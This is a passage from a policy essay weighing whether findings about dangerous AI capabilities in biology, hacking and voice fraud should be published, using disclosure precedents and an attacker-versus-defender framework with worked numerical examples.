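Underestimates may be worse, and the company reports of 2025 made them hard to detect. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Of the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting it reported, its o3 model came close to the maximum score on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. A reader could easily conclude that o3 could already give novices this help, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought otherwise.

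The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI judged that its models were not yet good enough at such puzzles to be dangerous, but didn't say what score would be dangerous. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but didn't give Opus 4's scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Meta said it had tested its open-weight Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats, but published no results.

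Even a published score can be far too low. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for the model informally known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, on which METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the gap was much bigger than the 0.03 improvement from this model to the next version of Sonnet in Anthropic's own tests. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

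People noticed the gap in the first case because METR could run the same tasks. Far fewer outsiders can run a private test on biological weapons, so an underestimate of that size could go unnoticed until someone misused the model.

### People who never get the warning

Withholding a finding can also mean that well-meaning people repeat it by accident. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations found that a virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics thought publication could only help someone trying to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, partly because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be.

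Some experts later thought the paper had helped the security field by showing that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues are more doubtful. They think the arguments for disclosure needed to be stronger here than in the botulinum case, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

Suppose several AI developers have found that a certain kind of model gives real help with an attack, but have kept quiet. A rival preparing to release an open-weight model of that kind might not test for the problem, and it can't recall the model after release.

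More broadly, withholding findings about what AI models can do may lead people to underestimate the models and take too few precautions. A developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is may protect it poorly against theft or rely on safeguards that the model can bypass. Governments tend to respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and public evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. Withholding findings is therefore not a safe default if much of the danger comes from being taken by surprise.

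In 2023, supporters of sharing test results argued that people who build language models already have a good idea of what the models can do, so publication mostly informs people outside the field. They were mainly responding to the fear that publication would speed up AI development, and the argument is a good answer to that fear. It is less reassuring about misuse, because the people outside the field include unskilled attackers as well as officials and hospital managers.

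The case for publishing also depends on somebody acting on the results. If the developer would release the model anyway and governments would do nothing, attackers may be the main readers who change what they do. The record so far is mixed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite a public warning from two governments. With Fable 5, a private warning led to the model going offline within about a day, but legitimate users lost access too, and the episode drew a great deal of publicity.

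### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication would help attackers more than defenders. They set aside accidents and the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so their framework covers only part of the decision to publish.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they would read and understand it, and how much else they would need for an attack. Knowledge meant for defence can also help them, as when the design of a detection system shows how to evade it.

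Defenders may already know about the problem, in which case a warning adds little. If they don't, the warning's value depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how publication affects attackers and defenders in several fields. Publishing software flaws often favours defenders, because a maintainer can usually write a patch within weeks and computers can install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. No simple remedy short of giving up master keys was fully effective, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing research on enriching uranium favours attackers even more, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

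The table applies the framework to two AI findings. In the first, evaluators report that a model found a flaw in a server program. In the second, they report that a certain open-weight model imitates voices well enough for fraud. The second is based on a real case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone.

| | Flaw in a server program | Voice fraud with an open-weight model |
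|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | A few, given time | Many know that such fraud exists, fewer know which model is best |
| What else do they need? | Working attack code, which AI agents can increasingly write | A recording, a target and a plausible story |
| Would defenders have known? | The maintainer probably not | Banks know the danger but may underestimate the quality |
| Who would work on a solution? | The maintainer | Banks, employers and telephone companies, none of them in charge |
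| Is there a good solution? | Yes, a patch removes the flaw | Only partial ones, such as calling back on a known number |
| How does it spread? | Mostly by automatic update | Each organisation has to change its habits |

An invented example shows how much depends on the last two rows. Suppose ten attackers already know about the server flaw, and that without publication the maintainer would take a year to find and fix it. The attackers would then have 3,650 attacker-days to use the flaw. If publication brings in 20 more attackers but leads to a fix within 30 days, the total falls to 900. If the evaluators tell only the maintainer, who also takes 30 days, it falls to 300.

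The first of those comparisons changes if many users don't install the fix. Suppose some users stay exposed for the rest of the year and the 30 attackers keep attacking them. If more than about 27% of users stay exposed, immediate publication does more harm than silence. If the evaluators tell the maintainer first and publish on the day of the fix, publication does more harm than silence only if more than a third stay exposed.

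Thirty days may also be optimistic when an AI system finds thousands of flaws. To avoid swamping maintainers, Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them, which slowed the fixes. A flaw that a maintainer could easily patch may therefore stay open for months.

Carlini and colleagues still expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them heavily. Anthropic sells such models and has an interest in this forecast, though its researchers also warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

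No fix would end the danger from the voice model. If ten criminals would use it without publication and 30 would use it afterwards, attacker-days over a year rise from 3,650 to 10,950. Publication then reduces the total harm only if the warning leads defenders to cut the harm each criminal does by more than two thirds. That is a large cut for call-back rules and detection software to achieve. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that detecting artificial voices might require listening in on calls, and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations.

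"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which people can't patch the way they patch software. This still holds for voice fraud, but it is less true of hacking with AI, which often targets software that people can repair.

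A warning doesn't have to name the model. Suppose evaluators announce only that voice imitation is now good enough to fool colleagues, and the number of criminals using it rises from 10 to 12 instead of to 30. The warning still reduces total harm if it helps defenders cut the harm per criminal by more than a sixth. Once a bank knows that a familiar voice no longer proves who is calling, it can change its rules without knowing which model imitates voices best.
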